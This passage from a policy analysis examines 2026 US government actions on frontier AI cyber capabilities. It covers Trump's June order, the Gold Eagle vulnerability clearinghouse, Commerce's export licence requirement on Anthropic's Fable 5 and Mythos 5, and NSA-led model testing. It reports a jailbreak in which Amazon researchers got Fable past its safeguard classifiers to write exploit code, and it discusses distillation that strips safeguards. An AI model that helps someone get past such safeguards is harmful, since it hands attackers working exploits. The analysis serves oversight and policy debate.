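| Threshold for covered models | The NSA's director | Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the test together | On the decision: the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others in Defense |
| Early access for the government | Each developer, because it is voluntary | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | White House officials, and Commerce through its standards institute, NIST |
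| Choice of trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process | The same officials as for early access |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury, with companies that volunteer | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |
| Directives to civilian agencies | Homeland Security | CISA | The White House budget office, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director |

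In the June 2 order, Trump assigned Commerce only an advisory role, through NIST. He did not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, which had no defined role in deciding which models were dangerous.

In section 3(c), Trump added that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new AI models. Officials cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law ten days later to require a licence for two Anthropic models.

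Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or to commit other crimes while doing so.

### Treasury's clearinghouse

Trump did not explain in the order why Treasury should lead on software flaws. Treasury is responsible for helping banks manage their risks, but the same flawed program may run in a bank, a hospital and a power station. CISA had more obvious experience, having helped coordinate months of repairs after hackers exploited a widespread flaw in the logging program Log4j in 2021. Its loss of staff may have made it a less attractive choice in 2026.

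A clearinghouse can help keep several companies from scanning the same software and sending separate reports to the people who maintain it. Treasury's partners can divide up the scanning, check whether a reported flaw is real, and decide which repairs matter most. This is particularly useful to volunteers who maintain free software and have little time to sort through thousands of reports.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, according to *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026). That was 12 days after the deadline for forming it. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build a platform for receiving reports, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

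A White House official said that Gold Eagle would use models including Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. The Defense Department was a partner in Gold Eagle, although it was still treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and prioritising flaws, but did not say how many had been fixed. That number would be a better test of its success, since by May developers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic had discovered. Funding may also be a problem, because Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

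Companies also had legal reasons to hesitate. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that information they shared with Gold Eagle might later be subpoenaed. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect them, but they would need to check that it covered what they shared.

### Where CAISI fits

CAISI, Commerce's testing office within NIST, had inherited agreements that gave the government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. Trump did not name CAISI in the June order, so its formal role in the new system was limited to providing whatever advice NIST requested.

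Trump also left CAISI's agreements in place. A developer could still take a model to CAISI for voluntary testing and then go through the new process with the NSA, Treasury and CISA. CAISI can test for a wider range of dangers, while the NSA can use secret intelligence to judge whether a model would give an attacker something new.

The drawback of this arrangement is duplication. Meserole told Congress two days after the order that officials should strengthen existing channels, including CAISI's, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. His members have an interest in dealing with fewer offices, but his argument is sound. Engineers who have already worked with CAISI's testers would have to negotiate new rules on secrecy and access with different agencies.

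The Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's agreements did not cover every leading developer or require the government to publish the results. These limits could justify a new system, but the new framework did not solve either problem because it was also voluntary and its tests were classified.

### The draft Trump refused to sign

Trump had nearly signed a similar order in late May. The White House invited AI executives to the ceremony, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by opponents including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

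The draft was also voluntary and contained the same statement about compulsory licensing. The main change shortened the testing period from up to 90 days to up to 30. Companies had argued that a longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Officials had clearly scaled back the testing period, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate committee on June 3 that the order struck a good balance and disputed that they had scaled it back, FedScoop (2026) reported.

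Thirty days may be enough to run prepared tests but leaves less time to investigate a surprising result. If testers found on day 25 that a model could break into a common type of industrial controller, they would have five days to confirm the finding and warn operators before the model went to trusted partners. The developer could agree to wait longer, but it would lose time to its competitors.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that cooperation would remain voluntary.

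Ropes & Gray best explains how both could be right. The order does not require anyone to take part, but once most leading developers do, a company that stays out may look careless to customers, investors and courts. The firm adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are secret and the public cannot comment on them. Ropes & Gray says the NSA leads the group designing the test, though Trump gave Treasury and Homeland Security equal parts in the design. The NSA's advantage is that its director makes the final determination.

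### Misuse and theft

The order is mainly about what people might do with a powerful model and does much less to prevent the theft of one. Trump mentioned theft by adversaries in the statement of policy but did not assign any department to protect developers' model weights.

If an engineer took a bribe from a foreign intelligence service and copied a model's weights onto a drive, CISA's directives would not apply to the engineer's employer, because they bind only civilian agencies. The clearinghouse deals with faulty software, and the NSA's test would measure the model's abilities without examining who could copy it. Prosecutors could charge the engineer under other laws, but section 4 prioritizes crimes that involve the use of AI.

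When developers give the government access to their models, the order requires terms covering secrecy, cybersecurity and disloyal insiders. These terms matter because a government copy would be another target for thieves. Trump left open whether officials would receive the weights or use the model over a network, which would be safer. Even without the weights, a federal database of sensitive details about several companies' models would attract foreign spies, as the Congressional Research Service warned.

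Misuse and theft are hard to separate in practice. A thief with a copy of Mythos could ignore Anthropic's limits on who could use it and attack the hospitals that CISA was trying to defend. Meserole made a similar point about distillation, which can transfer a model's abilities to a rival without the model's safeguards. He thought efforts to protect infrastructure would fail unless the government also dealt with distillation.

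Cable was more sceptical about containing these abilities. He estimated that the best open models matched leading ones released three to six months earlier, so he wanted the government to concentrate on making software safer. If he was right, protecting a model's weights would give defenders only a few months, but those months would be valuable while most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed.

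Trump addressed theft more directly on June 5, in the memorandum that replaced Biden's. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it directs agencies to guard leading models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The agencies would do this only through the memorandum's partnerships with willing companies. According to the White House text, the work could also include defences against distillation, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and security research too difficult for companies to do alone. Trump gave Homeland Security no part in these partnerships, although it is responsible for the developers' sector.

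## June 12 to 30, 2026: Commerce requires a licence for two Anthropic models

A week after Trump signed the June 2 order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of Project Glasswing companies to use in defending computer systems. Both had the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence to export either version to anyone in the world, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans.

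Fable's main safeguards against hacking were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too. This annoyed users, but someone who got slightly past the classifiers would probably reach only harmless material. The company expected people to find such bypasses, known as jailbreaks, and expected most to be narrow, unlocking a single behaviour. It worried much more about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and thought someone would probably find one eventually.

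Before Fable's release, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government then approved the release, as iTnews reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

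### Amazon's warning

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. When it later gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's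 small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. The result for Kimi especially weakens the case for an export control, because a Chinese military hacker would not have needed Fable for these tasks. Still, the comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials may have feared that further use of the same method could unlock abilities only Mythos had, which nobody could have ruled out in an afternoon.

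### The June 12 letter

Anthropic received the is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei that "until further notice" the company needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco.

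Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the letter. To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to know the legal status of every user. A network address suggests where someone is, but not their citizenship or whether they have a green card. If only one of two Canadian colleagues at the same Boston company had a green card, Anthropic would have had to block the other. It had no reliable way to check users' status in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

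The shutdown therefore went further than Lutnick's order. It cut off Americans, who could still lawfully use both models, and companies that were using Mythos to repair their software. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have restored access to organisations it had vetted, as it did two weeks later with Commerce's approval.

Commerce had sent this kind of letter before, but for much narrower purposes. Nvidia received one in 2025 about exports of certain products to China (HSF Kramer, 2026), but could still sell those chips elsewhere. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented and said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out one company.

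Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which Defense had already designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by saying the letter showed he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But Amazon had reported a problem with Fable in particular, which gave officials a reason to start with that model.

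### The exemption and the withdrawal

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what the company had to do to get the requirement lifted. They wanted answers by June 26.

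On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which partly reopened access to Mythos. He withdrew the whole requirement on June 30.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Power that Lutnick reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence for every destination and foreign person | The same | To keep the requirement until further notice |
| June 26 | No licence for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees | No change | To alter the list or the requirement |
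| June 30 | No licence | No licence | To reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

The second letter listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This made some sense, because Commerce could check a hundred organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable.

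The exemption for Anthropic's staff was harder to justify. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that it applied only to Mythos, but the dispute was about Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein had warned earlier in June that a control on the weights could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

Lutnick based the June 30 withdrawal on three commitments from Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

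Anthropic described its plans in more detail:

- give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing
- join Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for leading developers

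Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos returned only to the American organisations approved on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it kept coordinating with the government on giving others access to Mythos.

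Commerce had used its power over exports to obtain something close to a security requirement, since the threat of another licence requirement gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep its commitments. But the published commitments mainly concern misuse, and none specifically requires Anthropic to protect its weights against theft. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that Lutnick had set no criteria for reimposing the licence requirement and had promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

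Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. Anthropic proposes to score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. The government could have used such a scale on June 12, when the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the finding justified a recall.

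### Interim controls without the first step

According to Mayer Brown, one of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817, the 2018 provision on emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls by letter.

Congress gave Commerce this power over technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", as section 4817 appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Subsection (a) is the interagency process, with its period for public comment. No public record shows that officials had taken Fable, Mythos or models like them through that process. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had complied with it. (They cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirement exists.)

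The government's best answer is that an interim control is useful only if it is quick. If Commerce had to wait for public comments on every new model, it could not use interim controls in emergencies, when they would matter most. Congress expressly allowed officials to use classified information, so they might have identified the danger in secret and acted before a foreign intelligence service could exploit it.

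That is a sensible reason to change the law, but it does not fit the current text well. The interim control lets Commerce act after officials have identified a technology but before Commerce has published a regulation. Officials can deliberate in secret, but a public comment period has to be open. Commerce could point to the comments it took on emerging technologies until January 2019, but that was more than seven years before Anthropic released the models.

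The section fits a worldwide requirement better. Congress required licences for at least the embargoed countries and set no upper limit, so Commerce could require a licence for every country, though it must take into account existing country restrictions and the technology's likely uses and users. In the June 12 letter, Lutnick set the same requirement for Canada and China. BIS's 2025 control on weights was also worldwide but much more lenient towards close allies.

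Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" such as publications and films from restrictions under the President's emergency economic powers. Critics have partly overlooked this limit. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the protection as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, which is true of the regulations in general, but Congress wrote it into section 4817. The limit could matter if a court decided that a chatbot or its answers were informational materials. That argument seems reasonable for a chatbot's essay on tax policy but much weaker for working attack code.

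### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that pose an unacceptable risk of helping certain countries' military intelligence. His letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models or obtain them through diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis.

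The rule's definitions are narrow, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the users as the intelligence organisations of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A separate rule covers other government intelligence agencies. The forbidden uses are supporting those military organisations by developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing items on the government's munitions list or under certain military entries on Commerce's list.

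Suppose a GRU officer asked Fable to find flaws in a hospital's computers. The officer is plainly a military-intelligence user, and the rule covers the risk that an item will be diverted to such a user, whatever the use. Commerce would therefore have a strong case if it knew the user was a GRU officer. Showing a military-intelligence end use would be harder, because Commerce would have to connect the request to a listed military item, perhaps the hacking system that would carry out the attack.

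Commerce would have a much weaker case for requiring a licence to serve a Canadian accountant. Canada is not one of the rule's countries of concern, and BIS lists by name every organisation that counts as a military-intelligence user outside those countries. Commerce would have to argue that a GRU officer could pose as the accountant, or that the accountant might pass on what Fable produced. This argument has some merit for a service sold over the internet, since a foreign agent can open an account through a company in Toronto. If Anthropic could not tell the agent from the accountant, restricting only China and Russia would not have kept the model from their intelligence services.

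But the same agent could pose as an American or pay one for access, and the letter did not cover Americans. If the risk of disguise justifies a licence requirement for all foreigners, the list of countries seems to serve no purpose. The phrase "specific exports" also seems too narrow to cover every export of a product to every foreigner. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule this way.

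If Anthropic had applied for a licence for a Canadian bank, it would have faced the rule's presumption of denial. It would also have had to report everything it knew about the military-intelligence use that made the licence necessary, though for most banks it would have had nothing to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had another power that might have fitted better. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which introduced the military-intelligence controls, also restricted some activities of Americans connected with military-intelligence uses. Restricting activities would avoid much of the argument about whether a chat is an export. But the restriction would still need a connection to military intelligence, so it would not justify cutting off everyone in Canada.

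### Is a model "technology"?

Both grounds also apply only if export law covers what Commerce is controlling. Under ECRA, technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". They also list "models" as a form that technology can take. But Mayer Brown traces that word to 1996 or earlier, so it probably referred to things like engineering models.

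In the letter, Lutnick named the Fable and Mythos models but did not say which part of them Commerce regarded as technology. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities, and the answer differs for each.

| What Commerce might control | Is it technology? | Whom would the control affect? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone who receives a copy |
| The answers | Some of them, if they contain information needed for a controlled item | Foreign users who receive those answers |
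| Use of the running model | Doubtful, because users do not receive the model | Every foreign user |

BIS had classified model weights as technology in its 2025 rule and could have started enforcing that rule again, but this would not have stopped anyone from using Fable's public chatbot. Controls on weights are meant to keep people from obtaining a model, whereas Amazon's researchers had found a problem with what people could do with the model while it stayed on Anthropic's servers.

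Controlling the models' answers would address the problem more directly. If Fable gave a foreign hacker unpublished information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer could count as technology, and the hacker would certainly have received it. BIS had recognised this possibility in its 2014 opinion on cloud software. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Lutnick did not limit the letter to dangerous answers or identify the items the models might help someone make.

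To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal argument therefore depends on how well the classifiers work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have been trying to control the models' offensive output without claiming authority over AI models in general, but Lutnick did not make that narrower claim in the letter.

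### Is a chat a "release"?

A chat with Fable would be a deemed export only if it released technology or source code to the user. BIS's 2016 rule and its three cloud opinions suggest that it does not.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the more general argument for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI models. Someone who can use a model for an hour may gain as much as someone who receives a technical manual, and an intelligence service that wants to break into a network may not care where the model's weights are stored.

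Distillation strengthens the argument. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers extracted abilities from its models by asking them huge numbers of questions. If enough chats can transfer much of what a model can do, Commerce might reasonably treat access as a way of transferring the technology.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that people can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is fair as a reading of the regulations, although distillation may be easier for a well-funded AI company than reconstructing source code is for most programmers. A larger difficulty for Commerce is that one person's chat is not enough to distil a model, and since almost any chatbot can be distilled, this theory would require licences for far more than Fable and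 Mythos.

If access does count as receiving the model, the exclusion for widely disseminated software might apply to Fable, because Anthropic had offered it to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could argue that its users either had not received the model, so there was no export, or had received it, so it was already public. The second claim is uncertain because Anthropic kept the weights secret and controlled every account, and it would not help with Mythos, which only a few partners could use.

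Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by export law. The House passed it in January 2026. Critics reasonably ask why Congress would need the bill if Commerce already had that power. Together with BIS's opinions, the bill makes the broad reading harder to defend, although a bill that only one chamber has passed does not prove what existing law means.

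The main requirement of the June 12 letter concerned the "export" of the models and did not mention access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. If he was right, Anthropic could have left Fable running and restricted only who handled the weights. But it would have been reckless for Anthropic to rely on that reading over a weekend, because it faced criminal penalties.

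On June 26, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place for trusted partners "to access" Mythos, and then that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to "export" it to them, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. This wording removed much of the doubt about his view, since he evidently considered access and export to be the same thing.

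Commerce has a good legal case for controlling the weights and a plausible one for controlling certain dangerous answers. But the worldwide shutdown depended on its weak case for requiring a licence before any foreigner may ask a chatbot a question.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with Commerce rather than suing, so the legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which makes technology for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington (case number 1:26-cv-02225), asking a judge to cancel the order.

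According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion also invoked the law on emergency economic powers and the protection for informational materials.

Congress had made such a case difficult to win. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempted almost everything Commerce does under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on making regulations and on court review. Without the exemption, a judge could have considered whether Commerce had weighed the evidence and explained its decision reasonably. The exemption largely removed that argument, which would have been one of Legion's best because Lutnick had explained so little.

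A company can still argue that Commerce has gone beyond the powers Congress gave it, but it has to show more than a doubtful reading of the law. In a 2022 case about export restrictions on foreign companies accused of human rights abuses, Judge Gregory Katsas described the challengers as claiming that Commerce had broken "clear and mandatory" legal limits. Such challenges are hard to win. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the delivery company's complaint about export-control enforcement.

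By that standard, Legion's strongest argument was probably that nobody had identified the models through the process in section 4817, because Congress wrote that step into the statute. The argument that a chat is not a release may be a better reading of the regulations, but a judge could find the question too unsettled to conclude that Commerce had clearly broken the law. Even winning on section 4817 might not have been enough, because Lutnick had also relied on the military-intelligence rule.

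Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The judge therefore never decided whether Commerce could require a licence for remote use of a model. Lutnick had withdrawn the letter without conceding that Commerce lacked this power, so Commerce could claim it again.

### Who made the decision

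Lutnick signed the letters, but Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about them at a budget hearing on July 14. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), described the agency's mission as protecting the "crown jewels" of the American economy. He revealed most of what he said about the letters in his answers to questions.

Kessler said the June 12 letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He would not say whether Jassy had called the White House. He told Representative Pramila Jayapal that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI, Commerce's testing office.

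Commerce therefore did almost all of the work. Its CAISI assessed the danger, by Kessler's account, and the department imposed the licence requirement. Defense had no formal vote, although the letter rested partly on a threat from foreign military intelligence that the NSA knows far more about than Commerce does. Homeland Security had no visible role. Anthropic later named the parts of the government it had worked with over the previous ten weeks, including Treasury, Commerce and the National Cyber Director's office, and did not mention Homeland Security or CISA by name.

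Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The company says CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Testers could believe that and still think the remaining risk was too high for a model with these abilities. But without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI recommended the requirement, only supplied facts, or learned of the decision afterwards.

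Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing advanced models and expected more rules on the release of such models, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. But when Representative Keith Self, a Republican, suggested that Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A developer preparing its next release would have learned little from these remarks about what BIS wanted.

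### Why the June 2 order did not prevent the letter

Spencer Fane's lawyers see a striking tension between the letter and Trump's statement ten days earlier that section 3 of his order did not authorise compulsory licensing. The tension is more political than legal, because Trump's statement limits only section 3 and Lutnick relied on export law.

Anthropic could not have avoided the letter by using the new framework, since officials had until August 1 to design it. The company had also already let the government test Fable before release, which was much of what Trump wanted. The letter is therefore hard to see as a penalty for refusing to cooperate, unless Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak.

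Kessler nevertheless linked the two systems in his testimony when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer can still legally decline the tests, but Commerce might respond with a licence requirement that takes effect the same day.

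OpenAI had already accepted limits, though it is not publicly known to have received a licence requirement. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". On June 30 Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required AI models to have government approval before release.

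## August to December 2026: testing led by the NSA and warnings about copied models

On August 3, 2026, two days after the deadline in Trump's June order, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework for testing powerful AI models was ready. The White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration then decided to keep the text secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could read it.

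Outsiders have had to piece the framework together from the order, officials' remarks and companies' announcements.

| Who | Known role | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (Defense) | Runs the classified test of hacking ability; its director decides which models are covered | The threshold and the results |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helped design the test and the framework; advises on which models are covered | Whether it examines any models itself |
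| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests for a wider range of dangers under its own agreements with developers | Possibly all its new findings |
| Developers | Decide whether to give the government early access; help choose trusted partners | Which of them have agreed, and on what terms |

The most likely participants are the companies that already let CAISI test models before release. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, these are Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But their agreements are with Commerce and don't show that any of the five has given an unreleased model to the NSA.

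CAISI may also no longer be allowed to publish its findings on leading models. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been told to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports are right, CAISI can still warn a developer about a danger, but outside researchers can no longer check its work.

Developers can decline to hand over a model early, but the order tells the NSA to assess models' hacking abilities whether or not their makers cooperate, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The NSA could wait until a model goes on sale and test it then. It may not tell the developer the result, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that a company can neither see the benchmark nor contest it. The label carries no legal penalty, but a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking would help an official draft an export-control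 letter.

### Partners and open models

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access to new models, but that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Commerce approved a list of similar length for Mythos in June. A hospital group that is not on the list cannot find out what it would have to do to join.

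A bank that can scan its software with a new model for a month before criminals get it has a real advantage over a bank without early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI* objects that agencies choose partners and assess models through internal processes, and proposes published criteria and independent assessment. Publishing criteria would do the government very little harm, since a rule such as "operates a regional power grid" reveals nothing about how the NSA tests a model.

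The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth" (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

This exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The best argument for the exclusion is that open models have trailed the leading closed ones by some months, so while that gap lasts, the NSA will usually have seen similar abilities already.

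Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its release, and American developers would lose one of their more experienced outside testers under a ban.

### What the NSA wants

Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he described many conversations with leading developers but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased system for early testing.

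"Access" could mean that the NSA sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, runs a copy on its own servers, or tests what a model can break into on a classified network. Only a copy on government machines creates a second set of weights that a spy could steal. The NSA is probably better than most AI companies at protecting such a copy, but the developer would have to trust defences it can't inspect.

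The NSA also wants to use the models. The New York Times reported that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Representative Jim Himes had argued in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One (2026)). The administration was then still debating whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should oversee testing.

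There is a good case for having the NSA test models, since it knows what skilled attackers can already do and can judge what a model adds. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may prefer that others not have the same tool yet, or that software makers not fix a flaw it is using. Officials could manage this conflict by having someone else decide when models are released. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials have done this.

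Commerce's June licence requirement led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5, and parts of the NSA lost access to the model, Defense One reported. The letter imposing the requirement did not forbid American agencies to use the model. But Commerce had skipped interagency review, where the Defense Department could normally have pointed out that its own staff depended on it.

### A licence in all but name?

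The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The argument depends on Commerce's power over companies. In June the department showed that it could get a model taken off the market in an evening, and Kessler later told Congress that companies knew BIS had tools to use against those that avoided the testing process. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch. A company that needs government approval to launch, and fears an export letter if it launches without it, is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

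In some respects, a developer under the order is worse off than an export licence applicant. The export regulations set deadlines and let disagreements between departments go to higher committees. De Mooy points out that the order's "up to thirty days" does not specify when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. She wants the developer to be free to release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

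The administration's answer is in the order, where Trump wrote that nothing in the section on testing authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Companies may decline to take part, and De Mooy agrees that the government can't compel them under the order alone. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block any permitting scheme that lacked plausible support in a statute.

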